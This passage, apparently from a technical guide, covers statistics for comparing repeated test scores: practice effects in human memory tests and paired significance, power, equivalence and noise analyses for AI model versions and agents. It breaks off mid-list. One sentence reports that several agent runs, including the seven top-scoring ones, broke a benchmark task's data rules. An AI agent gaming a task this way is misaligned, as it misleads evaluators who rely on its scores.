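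With aging and other factors held constant, healthy participants' delayed recall rose by 0.47 SD per visit for the story and 0.31 SD for the list. Gains in immediate recall did not clearly differ between the two tests. The list's smaller gain in delayed recall may be due to the alternating lists, but a story with a logical order may also be easier to retain than a list of words. Since there were only two lists, participants heard the first one again at their third visit. Some participants may also have known the story before the study began, because it has changed little over the decades.

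### Making forms comparable

Alternate forms can differ in difficulty, and if the second form is easier, an unchanged patient will appear to improve. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping the features that determine difficulty, changing only surface details, and then testing the new items on a sample of people. But keeping those features also makes it easier for test takers to reuse their strategies, so the forms that are easiest to match in difficulty may be the least effective at removing practice effects.

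Counterbalancing lets researchers measure a difference in difficulty separately from practice. They randomly assign half of the participants to take form A and then form B, and the other half to take them in the opposite order. Suppose people gain 5 points on average going from A to B, and 1 point going from B to A. If form B is easier by d points and practice adds p points, then:

p + d = 5

p − d = 1

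Practice therefore adds 3 points, and form B is 2 points easier. This assumes that taking form A first helps people on form B as much as taking B first helps them on A.

In a study where equal numbers of people take the two forms in each order, the difference in difficulty cancels out of the average change. It remains in the score change of a single patient who takes A and then B, so a clinician would have to subtract the 2 points. That correction may still be wrong for a very weak or very strong patient, because two forms with the same average difficulty can differ at the extremes.

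### Testing twice before treatment

Scores often rise most on the first retest, so some researchers use a double baseline. They give the test twice before treatment starts and measure change from the second score. If a patient scores 50 and 54 before treatment and 55 afterwards, the measured change is 1 point instead of 5.

A double baseline removes only the first gain. In the working-memory studies, it would have removed the first gain of 0.28 SD but left the next gain of 0.18 SD. The multiple sclerosis patients would have needed well over a year of monthly tests to reach their plateau. Gavett and colleagues also saw gains continue beyond the third annual visit, and doubt that researchers can entirely eliminate practice effects from memory tests.

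A clinical trial can account for the remaining gains by giving a placebo group the same tests on the same schedule. Aschenbrenner and colleagues point out that this works only if practice affects both groups equally and simply adds to the effect of the treatment.

### How practice can hide a decline

Suppose a patient's true ability falls by 1 SD on a test with a reliability of 0.80. Without practice, the simple reliable change index has about a 35% chance of detecting the decline at the 1.96 threshold. If the patient also gains 0.81 SD from practice, the average gain by the fourth time people take a working-memory test, that chance drops to about 5%. Subtracting the expected practice gain would bring it back to about 35% if the patient gained the average amount.

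Aschenbrenner and colleagues found a possible example of practice hiding decline in people with inherited mutations that cause early Alzheimer's disease. In an observational study with tests every one to three years, carriers without symptoms lost 0.12 SD per year on a symbol-and-digit test. In a drug trial with tests every six months, similar carriers showed no significant decline on the same test. The drugs had not improved cognition, so more frequent practice is a plausible explanation. Trial participants may also have tried harder because they hoped they were receiving an effective drug. The observational group was small, with only 35 symptom-free carriers.

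### When a missing gain is a warning sign

If healthy people improve with practice, a patient who doesn't may have trouble learning. In the same drug trial, carriers without symptoms improved at recalling a repeated story, but people without the mutation improved by about 0.15 SD more per year. Some researchers therefore want to measure practice effects as a sign of early disease instead of trying to remove them. That would favor repeating the same form, since an alternate form could remove part of the gain.

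Avila Pérez, Koppelmans and colleagues (2025), in *One-year practice effects predict long-term cognitive outcomes in Parkinson's disease*, tested this idea in 547 people who had Parkinson's disease but no cognitive impairment at the start. They computed a regression index of each person's change over one year, with 214 healthy people as controls. For each one-unit increase in a person's average index, the rate of later cognitive impairment was 54% lower and the rate of dementia was 72% lower.

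These results may reflect early decline as much as weak learning. The healthy group's average score on the symbol-and-digit test rose only from 47.1 to 47.6 over the year, so there was little practice effect to compare the patients against. The patients' average fell slightly, from 42.4 to 42.1. Some patients also met the study's criterion for impairment as early as 11 months after the first test, around the time of the retest that was meant to predict it.

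## Statistical tests for two versions given the same questions

An evaluator can give both versions of a model the same questions and compare their answers to each one. Suppose the old version answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly (60.0%) and the new one answers 625 (62.5%). Whether chance could explain the 2.5-point gain depends on how many questions each version got right that the other got wrong. Tests that use these counts address only chance and cannot detect a changed setup or leaked questions.

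### Splitting the variance

Miller shows that the variances from question noise and answer noise add up. If x is the model's chance of answering a given item correctly, then for n right-or-wrong items with K runs each:

variance of the score = [Var(x) + (average of x(1 − x)) / K] / n

The first term is question noise and the second is answer noise. Extra runs increase K, which shrinks only the second term, so they help little once that term is much smaller than the first.

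An evaluator who runs 500 questions ten times gets 5,000 answers, but answers to the same question are not independent, so a standard error that treats them as independent would be too small. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question, then computing the standard error from the 500 averages. If the model answers with a single token and no written reasoning, the evaluator can calculate the expected score on each question directly from the token probabilities, which removes the noise from sampling answers.

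Separate item scores also give a more precise estimate of answer noise than total scores do. Wang gives an example in which a model answers 100 items in each of five runs, with a 50% chance of getting each item right. The noise can be estimated from the spread of the five total scores, or by computing the variance within each item and averaging it over the 100 items. Both estimates are right on average, but the first has about 500 times the variance of the second.

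### Comparing the versions item by item

Two versions of a model usually find the same items hard. If a test happens to contain many hard items, both scores fall and the difference between them barely moves. A paired comparison takes this into account. With r for the correlation between the two versions' item scores, the standard error of the difference is

SE_diff = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

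An evaluator who treats the scores as independent leaves out the last term. In the example, the versions' answers line up as follows:

| | New version correct | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version correct | 540 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 85 | 315 |

The correlation between the two versions' item scores is about 0.70. The easiest way to get the paired standard error is to give each item a difference score, which is +1 if the new version gained it, −1 if it lost it, and 0 otherwise. The mean of these scores is 0.025 and their variance is 0.145 − 0.025², or about 0.144. Dividing the variance by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.2 points and a 95% confidence interval from +0.1 to +4.9 points. Treating the two versions' scores as independent gives a standard error of 2.2 points and an interval from −1.8 to +6.8 points, which includes zero, so the change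 would not be detected.

Pairing removes only the question noise that the versions share. Their answer noise is independent, so the evaluator has to average over more runs to reduce it. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two versions with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers that to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also used 500 software-repair tasks to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. The paired difference was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints.

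### Related items

The formulas so far treat items as independent draws, but questions about the same passage are not independent. Miller's clustered standard error corrects for this. To compute it, the evaluator subtracts the mean difference from each difference score, adds up the results within each group of related items, and squares each group's total. The sum of those squares, divided by n², is the squared standard error.

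The size of the correction for related questions varies widely between tests. MGSM contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. When Miller corrected for treating these 2,500 items as independent, the standard error for one model rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On a reading test called RACE-H, the correction raised the standard error by only about 10%.

Suppose the items in the 1,000-item example came from 100 passages with ten questions each, and the difference scores of two questions on the same passage had a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the mean difference would be 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, times as large. The standard error would rise from 1.2 to 1.7 points, and the confidence interval would run from about −0.7 to +5.7, so even this fairly weak correlation would make the gain inconclusive.

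*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applied a clustered correction to the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 items in 14 subjects. The paper counted a gap between models adjacent in the ranking as unresolved if the test was too small to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. Four of the nine gaps were unresolved when items were treated as independent, and six were unresolved when items were grouped by subject. The correction suits an evaluator who regards the 14 subjects as a sample of many possible ones. With so few groups, though, the clustered standard error is imprecise.

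### McNemar's test

In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar pointed out that only disagreements matter when deciding which of two paired proportions is higher. In the example, the versions agree on 855 items, and removing those would still leave the new version 25 items ahead. The other 145 items are flips, which one version gets right and the other gets wrong.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, use an exact one-sided form of the test to detect damage from methods that make models cheaper to run. Let b be the number of items lost and c the number gained. If the two versions are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain, so b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The p-value for a decline is the probability of at least b heads:

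p = Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed from k = b to k = b + c

Here C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to choose k flips out of b + c. To test for a gain, the evaluator swaps b and c. The chance of at least 85 heads in 145 tosses is about 0.023, and doubling it gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.046. An evaluator who had planned to test only for a decline would get a p-value of about 0.98, which is no evidence of a decline. Choosing the direction after seeing the scores doubles the false alarm rate, so the evaluator must choose it beforehand.

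McNemar's original test is an approximation that compares (b − c)² / (b + c), here 4.3, with a chi-square distribution, giving a two-sided p-value of 0.038. Choosing between the approximate and exact tests can matter when the p-value is near 0.05. Kotawala describes two models 0.46 points apart on 10,042 items, where the approximate test gives a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gives 0.054. The evidence is practically the same, so an evaluator should not treat one result as a discovery and the other as a failure.

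Kübler and colleagues also show the effect of pairing on a real model. They stored part of the working memory of Llama 3.1 8B in a less precise number format and ran 25,282 items. The model got 1,241 items wrong that it had previously got right, and 1,042 right that it had previously got wrong, so its accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points. That drop is about 1.8 standard errors if the two sets of scores are treated as independent, but 4.2 if they are paired by item (p = 0.00002). The number of flips alone would not have shown damage, because even an unchanged model flips some items on a rerun.

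If items earn partial credit or the evaluator averages several runs, there are no simple wins and losses to count. Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test for such scores. In its usual paired form, a computer randomly swaps the two versions' scores within items thousands of times and counts how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the observed one.

### How many items a test needs

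The number of items needed depends on the smallest true difference δ that the evaluator wants to detect. Miller's formula for paired comparisons is

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance across items of the difference between the two versions' chances of success, σ_A² and σ_B² are their average answer variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, the first factor is (1.96 + 0.84)², or 7.85. With one run of each version on right-or-wrong items, the second factor equals the churn, the share of items that flip in either direction, minus δ². The requirement therefore grows almost in proportion to the churn:

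| Churn | Items to detect 2.5 points | Items to detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 620 | 3,900 |
| 14.5% | 1,810 | 11,400 |
| 30% | 3,760 | 23,500 |

With 14.5% churn and a true gain of 2.5 points, a test on 1,000 items has only about 55% power. An evaluator who repeated the example with 1,000 new items would miss the gain almost half the time.

Extra runs help when new items are scarce. Miller gives the example of a 198-item test where ω² is 1/9 and each version has an answer variance of 1/6. Increasing the runs per item from one to ten lowers the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

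Kübler and colleagues point out that the number of items needed to detect a 0.2-point drop depends on the churn, the share of items that flip between right and wrong across the two versions. A one-sided 5% test with 95% power needs about 54,000 items at 2% churn and 270,000 at 10%. More churn makes a drop of a given size harder to detect because the losses stand out less among the other flips. But if the share of flips that are losses stays the same, the drop grows with churn and becomes easier to detect.

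Items that never flip between versions take compute to run but don't help show which version is better. Kübler and colleagues ran the original Llama model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness in its answers, then dropped the items it always got right or always got wrong. This removed almost half the test but kept 86% of the flips for one compressed version and 89% for another. The method is riskier for a newly trained version, which may fail on items that the old one always solved. The score on the remaining items also no longer estimates accuracy on the full test.

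### Tests with few items

The confidence intervals above rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent scores roughly follows a normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that this approximation is too poor for tests of fewer than a few hundred items. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with known true accuracies and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores thousands of times to estimate their variability, also produced intervals that were too narrow.

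The normal interval fails most obviously at extreme scores. If a model gets 20 out of 20 items right, the estimated variance is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Wilson or Bayesian interval instead. The Wilson interval includes every accuracy compatible with the observed score, using the standard error that each candidate accuracy would imply. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. The Bayesian interval assumes at first that every accuracy is equally likely, then updates that assumption with the results, which gives about the same range here. The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least the stated coverage but is often wider than necessary.

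To compare two versions on the same small test, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that allows for the correlation between the two versions' answers. The model also gives the probability that the new version is better, which a p-value does not. Their main simulations somewhat favor this approach because they drew accuracies from the same distributions that the Bayesian methods assumed. In simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than intervals based on a normal approximation.

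McNemar's exact test also avoids the normal approximation. Suppose that on a 50-item test, a new version gets seven items right that the old one missed, and misses one that the old one got right. The normal interval for the 12-point gain runs from about 1 to 23 points and excludes zero, but the exact two-sided p-value is 0.07. However, the exact test misses many real changes. With eight changed items, it reaches significance at the 5% level only if all eight change in the same direction, which happens by chance 0.8% of the time.

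Bowyer and colleagues accept confidence intervals based on the normal approximation for tests with thousands of items, and deliberately give no exact cutoff. At 100 items, 7.5% of intervals miss the true value instead of 5%, a moderate error. The error matters more for scores near 0 or 100%, and when evaluators split a large test into small categories.

### Several tests at once

Evaluators usually run many tests on a new version. If nothing has changed and they run 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The right correction for multiple tests depends on whether the evaluator wants to know which scores changed or only whether the version got worse anywhere.

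To find out which scores changed, the evaluator can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and detects slightly more real changes. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping when a p-value exceeds its threshold.

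False discovery control is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results the evaluator flags. In Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 method, the evaluator sorts the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/m, and flags that result and all those before it. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.03, and five above 0.2. Bonferroni and Holm each flag one result, and Benjamini and Hochberg's method flags four. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for common forms of positive correlation. This method suits a first screening that the evaluator will follow up, while Bonferroni or Holm is better if a single false alarm would be a serious problem.

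For the question of whether the version got worse anywhere, Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine the results:

- The pooled test adds up all losses and all gains and runs one McNemar test on the totals.
- The largest-drop test computes (b − c) / √(b + c) for each test and takes the highest value. A computer then simulates fair coin tosses to find how often chance alone produces a maximum that high.
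- Fisher's method adds up −2 × ln(p) over the tests and compares the sum with a chi-square distribution that has two degrees of freedom per test.

In their simulations, the pooled test was best at detecting a decline when scores fell slightly on every test, and the largest-drop test was best when the score fell on only one. Fisher's method came between them in both cases. Unlike the other two methods, the pooled test gives the same result however the evaluator groups items into tests.

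The three ways of combining results across benchmarks can disagree, as they did for one compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B. Across six benchmarks, it lost 577 questions that the original model had answered correctly and gained 549 that the original had missed, for a pooled p-value of 0.21. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lost 17 and gained only 4, and the largest-drop and Fisher tests both gave p-values of about 0.013. A cautious evaluator would multiply the smallest p-value by three to account for the three methods, which gives 0.04. Kübler and colleagues also tested nine other altered setups of the same model, so the drop on GPQA could still be chance.

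### Repeated looks

The same arithmetic applies over time. If a developer tests an unchanged model on fresh items 20 times at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is again 64%. If the developer instead keeps adding items to one comparison and recalculates the p-value after each batch, the tests share data and the chance is lower, about 25% for 20 equally spaced tests. But the chance keeps rising with more tests, so a developer who continues until a result is significant will eventually get one even if nothing has changed.

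Sequential tests let the evaluator check the results at any time without raising the false alarm rate. In one such test, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets a fraction of the current total on each flip being a gain. If the versions are equally accurate, the bets are fair, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore declare an improvement as soon as the gambler has 20 dollars.

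This flexibility reduces statistical power. In the example with 85 gains and 60 losses, the best fixed stake was about 17% of the gambler's money on every flip. Nobody could have known that in advance, and even that stake would have left the gambler with only 8.7 dollars. At the same rate, reaching 20 dollars would take about 1,400 items. Kotawala found that using a sequential test on the MMLU-Pro leaderboard roughly doubled the threshold and left one more gap unresolved.

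Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, use betting to save on human grading. Their method classifies an update as improved, worsened or negligibly different, within a tolerance that the developer sets. An AI judge first predicts the outcome for every prompt, which is +1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. People then grade one prompt at a time, and each grade corrects the judge's average prediction:

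estimate = average prediction + (human grade − judge's prediction) / relative chance of picking that prompt

If both versions give the same final answer, the outcome is 0 and nobody needs to grade the answer. Grading stops when the bets provide enough evidence for one of the three conclusions, and the chance of a wrong conclusion stays below the chosen level no matter when grading stops.

Choosing which prompts to grade is difficult. The usual approach, Neyman allocation, favors prompts on which the judge is unsure, so it rarely picks those on which the judge is confident. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version is right, so its prediction is close to +1, but the human grade is −1. Dividing that large error by the small chance of picking the prompt gives a huge correction. The gambler has to be able to survive a correction of that size, so every bet must stay small. Zhou and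 colleagues therefore have people grade a prompt more often if its outcome could fall far below the prediction. Their method needed fewer human grades than the alternatives, while Neyman allocation needed more as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%.

Their guarantee applies only to the given prompts and the answers already generated, so it does not cover question noise or answer noise. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) describes a method that covers answer noise. With it, evaluators can check every pair of models after each complete run while keeping the chance of any false alarm below a chosen level. This guarantee also applies only to a fixed set of items, so it does not extend to new questions of the same kind.

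### Showing that nothing important changed

A non-significant difference does not show that two versions are equally good, so an evaluator who wants to claim that nothing important changed needs an equivalence test. The usual one is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) traces to work by Schuirmann in the 1980s.

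The evaluator first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would be unimportant in practice. The evaluator then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a decline of at least that size and the other to rule out a gain of at least that size. If both succeed at the 5% level, the evaluator can declare the versions equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

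Suppose another new version loses 70 items out of 1,000 and gains 75. The change is +0.5 points, with a 90% interval from −1.5 to +2.5. The change is far from significant, but with a margin of 2 points the test does not show that the versions are equivalent either, so the result is inconclusive. An evaluator who cares only about declines could run just the first of the two tests and rule out a loss of 2 points. In the original example, the 90% interval runs from +0.5 to +4.5. With a margin of 5 points, that gain is statistically significant and the versions are also equivalent, so the change is probably real but too small to matter.

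Inconclusive results are common. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) analyzed 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, using an equivalence margin of 2 points. Among 309 comparisons from recent models, 17% showed equivalence, 6% showed a significant difference, and 78% showed neither. Singh also examined 16 published claims that compression had left a model's quality practically unchanged, none of which had stated a margin in advance.

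Equivalence tests need many items, and the number again depends on churn. Singh calculates that a margin of 2 points requires 2,164 items on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 749 on GPQA, a harder test. GPQA needs fewer because its typical churn is 4.8%, compared with 14.0% for MMLU. Both item counts are too low, however, because Singh's formula allows each one-sided test a 20% chance of failing. Both tests must succeed, so the overall power is about 60% instead of the intended 80%. Reaching 80% takes about 1.39 times as many items, or roughly 3,000 for MMLU and 1,040 for GPQA. These counts assume that the true difference is zero. More items are needed if there is a real difference, because it will be closer to the margin. Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed.

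The evaluator must choose the margin before seeing the results, because some margin will always be wide enough to include them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) instead reports the smallest margin that each result would have passed, and uses it only as a limit on the size of the effect. In one replication with 33 observations, the estimated effect was −0.08 standard deviations and the smallest passing margin was ±0.43. This rules out effects larger than 0.43, but an effect of 0.3 could still matter, so the researchers called the result inconclusive.

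## Repeat tests of an unchanged model

Comparing a model with itself shows how much results can differ when the model hasn't changed. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 items, using eight H100 chips, and repeated the run with the same command. They also changed the number of chips, the type of chip, and the software that runs the model, one at a time. In theory, none of this affects the answers. For comparison, they tested compressed versions of the model, which use less precise numbers and can really be worse.

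| What changed | Change in accuracy (points) | Items that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (identical rerun) | +0.02 | 1.31% |
| One chip instead of eight | +0.01 | 2.40% |
| Older A100 chips | +0.14 | 2.73% |
| Different software | +0.08 | 2.76% |
| 8-bit weights and intermediate results | +0.04 | 8.71% |
| 8-bit working memory | −0.79 | 9.03% |

The identical rerun flipped about 330 items, but the gains and losses nearly canceled out. Changing the hardware or software roughly doubled the number of flips, again with no significant change in accuracy. All four scores were slightly higher than the original, but this is weak evidence of a pattern because every comparison uses the same original run. If that run scored a little low by chance, all the others would tend to score higher.

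The two compressed variants flipped almost the same share of items, but only the one with 8-bit working memory lost accuracy. This is the damaged model from the previous section, and its losses clearly outnumbered its gains. The variant with 8-bit weights lost about 1,100 items and gained about as many.

Kübler and colleagues also tried a rule of thumb from a 2024 paper by Dutta and colleagues, which treats flips on at least 5% of items as a sign of damage. The rule would reject both variants, although one is as accurate as the original. It would also accept a compressed version of the larger Llama 3.3 70B that flipped only 4.2% of items but had a highly significant drop of 0.61 points.

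The flip rate is still useful for estimating noise. If nothing has changed and a share f of N items flips, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(f / N). On a 500-item test, this standard error is 0.5 points for the identical rerun and 0.7 points for the change of software. Random sampling adds much more noise. When Kübler and colleagues ran the model on MMLU-Pro at temperature 0.3, about 20% of items flipped each time, which would mean a standard error of 2.0 points on 500 items. A gain of 2.5 points would be about five standard errors for the identical rerun, but only 1.25 at temperature 0.3. These figures leave out question noise.

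### Why items flip at temperature 0

Even at temperature 0, rounding differences that depend on batch size can change a model's answers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that the calculation for any one batch can still be perfectly repeatable. But a server groups requests as they arrive, so a small difference in timing can put the same item in a batch of a different size. Using a different number of chips also changes the order of the additions, which may be why it flipped more items than the identical rerun did.

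Most rounding differences have no effect on the score. An item flips only if the model picks a different token and that token changes whether the final answer is correct. Replacing "the" with "that" may well leave the answer correct, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. Long chains of reasoning give the model more chances to pick a token that changes the result, so reasoning models probably flip more items than Llama 3.1 8B did.

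The number format also matters. The same researchers found that the probability of the top token varied with batch size roughly 5 to 11 times as much in the BF16 format as in FP16. Both formats use 16 bits per number, but FP16 uses three more of them for digits, which makes its rounding steps eight times finer.

### Answer noise is usually larger than question noise

Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang measured the noise from the choice of questions and the noise from variation in a model's answers to the same question. In paired comparisons, answer noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half that from varying answers. It was about one sixth as large for the two training runs that Wang compared on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks.

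Averaging helps a lot when answer noise dominates. With 36 runs per task, the answer noise in the SWE-bench comparison would also fall to a sixth of its original size, and the combined standard error would be √(1/36 + 1/36), or about 24% of the answer noise in a single run. Answer noise also dominated in the HumanEval example, which is why averaging added so much to pairing there.

Wang also found a simple rule for the total noise. For two models of similar accuracy p, each run once on the same N items, the standard error of the difference in their scores is roughly √(p(1 − p) / N). For two versions that score about 62% on 500 items, the standard error is 2.2 points, so a gain of 2.5 points would not be significant. Readers can apply this rule to published scores even without the results for each item. The rule underestimates the noise on multiple-choice tests where the models do little better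 than guessing.

Whether answer noise is larger than question noise can depend on the temperature setting. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise was answer noise at temperature 0.8 and question noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. At the lower temperature, repeated runs would give similar scores but would do little to show whether a gain extends to new questions.

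Averaging many runs can also reveal differences that users would never notice. Suppose one version has a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly and another has a 61% chance. With enough runs, the difference will be statistically significant. But if a product asks the model each question many times and uses the majority answer, both versions will be right almost every time.

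### Luck in training

Training itself involves chance, because developers start from random weights and feed in the data in a random order. Two training runs with the same method therefore produce different models, and repeated tests may confirm that one is better than the other.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied this with 20 models of one billion weights each. Ten runs varied the random starting weights and ten varied the order of the training data. The researchers also tracked scores within single training runs. For models of this size, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, spanned 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints. A developer who saved a different late checkpoint could have reported a noticeably different score.

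Few developers can afford to train a large model ten times, so Heineman and colleagues looked for a cheaper measure of training luck. Tests with more varied scores across late checkpoints also tended to have more varied scores across retrained models. The spread across late checkpoints explained 82% of the variation between tests in the effect of starting weights, and 86% of the variation in the effect of data order. Developers can therefore use the checkpoint spread to find which tests are sensitive to training luck. But it may not be the same size as the spread across retrained models, so a developer who needs the size of the effect still has to retrain at least a few small models.

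Estimating the spread also takes a fair number of checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues treated the spread across 30 checkpoints as the right value and found that 20 checkpoints were enough to come within 20% of it, with at least 95% probability, on 34 of 39 benchmarks and benchmark averages. This result is optimistic because they drew the 20 from the same 30. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, 20 checkpoints would come that close to the true spread only about 78% of the time.

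Adding questions does not remove training luck. One benchmark in the study had more than 30,000 questions written by a language model, yet its scores varied more between checkpoints than those on 300 questions from ARC Easy, an easier set of science questions. Averaging scores across several late checkpoints helped somewhat. When the researchers used the ranking of small models to predict the ranking of larger ones trained on the same data, averaging raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of 30 tests.

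Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. If the seed had no effect, about 5% of pairs should still differ significantly at the 5% level. More did on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and fewer did on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. How much the seed matters therefore depends on the test.

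A difference can be real for a particular checkpoint without being an effect of the new training method. Suppose a new version beats the old one by 2 points, with a standard error of 0.6 points from sampling questions and answers. The gain is more than three standard errors, so the new checkpoint is very probably better at this kind of question. But suppose also that scores vary between training runs of either method with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The standard error of the difference between the methods is then √(0.6² + 2 × 1.2²), or 1.8 points, and the gain is only 1.1 standard errors. A customer choosing between the two checkpoints can still rely on the gain, but a researcher who wants to credit the method would have to train several models each way.

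### Agents that take many steps

An agent is a model that works on a task in many steps, such as running commands and editing files. The software around it, called a scaffold, provides the tools and returns the results. Because each step builds on the previous ones, a small early difference can lead to a completely different solution.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models on SWE-bench Verified with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, running each combination ten times. Within each combination, the best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier, and with one scaffold it lowered the average score of the model DeepSWE-preview from 31.4% to 20.4%.

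The gap between the best and worst of ten runs is larger than the typical gap between two. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, ten runs will span about 4.6 points on average, while the standard error of the difference between two single runs is 2.1 points. A 3-point gain between single runs would still have an index of only 1.4. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, the number of runs each version needs is

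runs = 2 × 7.85 × SD² / δ²

where δ is the true difference. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each version needs 9 runs to detect a 2-point gain and 36 to detect a 1-point gain. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, quote the same two figures from Bjarnason and colleagues' power analysis. They apply only to these 500 tasks and do not allow for question noise.

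Much of the variation comes from tasks that an agent solves only some of the time. *AgentLens* (2026) tested the same setup of GLM-5.1 five times on 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Many of these changes canceled out, so the overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Scores on a single task can vary widely. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

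Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested agents on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of agent software and model 52 times each and scored the results on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a typical pairing, the standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared averages of three runs, the weaker pairing scored higher 28% to 44% of the time.

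The same study replaced a model with a larger one from the same family. Over about 150 runs each, the larger model scored 0.0091 higher, a gain of about seven standard errors. But if each model were run only once, the smaller one would still score higher 28% of the time. High scores also needed checking, because ten of the original 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's rules on using data.

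Large differences between versions can still stand out from the noise. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, reports three rounds for each of eight agents. The standard deviation between rounds ranged from 0.6 to 3.9 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash beat the earlier DeepSeek-V4-Flash by about 9 points in every round, so chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain the difference. But the ranking of three agents with averages between 17 and 21 points changed from round to round.

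### Time limits, memory and scaffolds

An agent's score also depends on the computer it works on. Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, specifies how much memory and processing power each task should get. In an experiment published in February 2026, Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource settings, from the specified amount to no limit. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026), the score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest setting (p < 0.01).

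The strictest setting left no room for brief spikes in demand, and 5.8% of attempts ended in infrastructure errors. Raising the limit to three times the specified amount mainly reduced these errors. The software company ZenML concludes in a summary of the experiment that agents with different resources and time limits are not really taking the same test.

A memory or time limit can also affect two versions differently. A new version that tends to install large software packages could run out of memory where its predecessor did not, and one that reasons for longer or runs on a busier server could run out of time. The resulting lower score would be real under those limits but might disappear under looser ones, so an evaluator should count timeouts and crashes separately from wrong solutions.

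For version 4.0 of its test, the Terminal-Bench team adopted Anthropic's approach. They ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Agents had fewer timeouts and errors on version 4.0 than on version 3.0.

The scaffold can matter just as much. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test of three models on 15 customer-service tasks with four scaffolds. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 0.267, or 4 tasks. But the noise in a single trial was about 0.133, or 2 tasks, so the test was too small to measure the effect precisely.

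### When a service changes under the same name

Evaluators who use a company's hosted model usually cannot see the software and hardware behind it. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's systems made Claude's answers worse while the model names stayed the same. InfoQ (2025) summarizes the company's account:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. At the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of them.
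- A wrong setting on one type of server corrupted some answers from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 on August 25–28, and from Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2.
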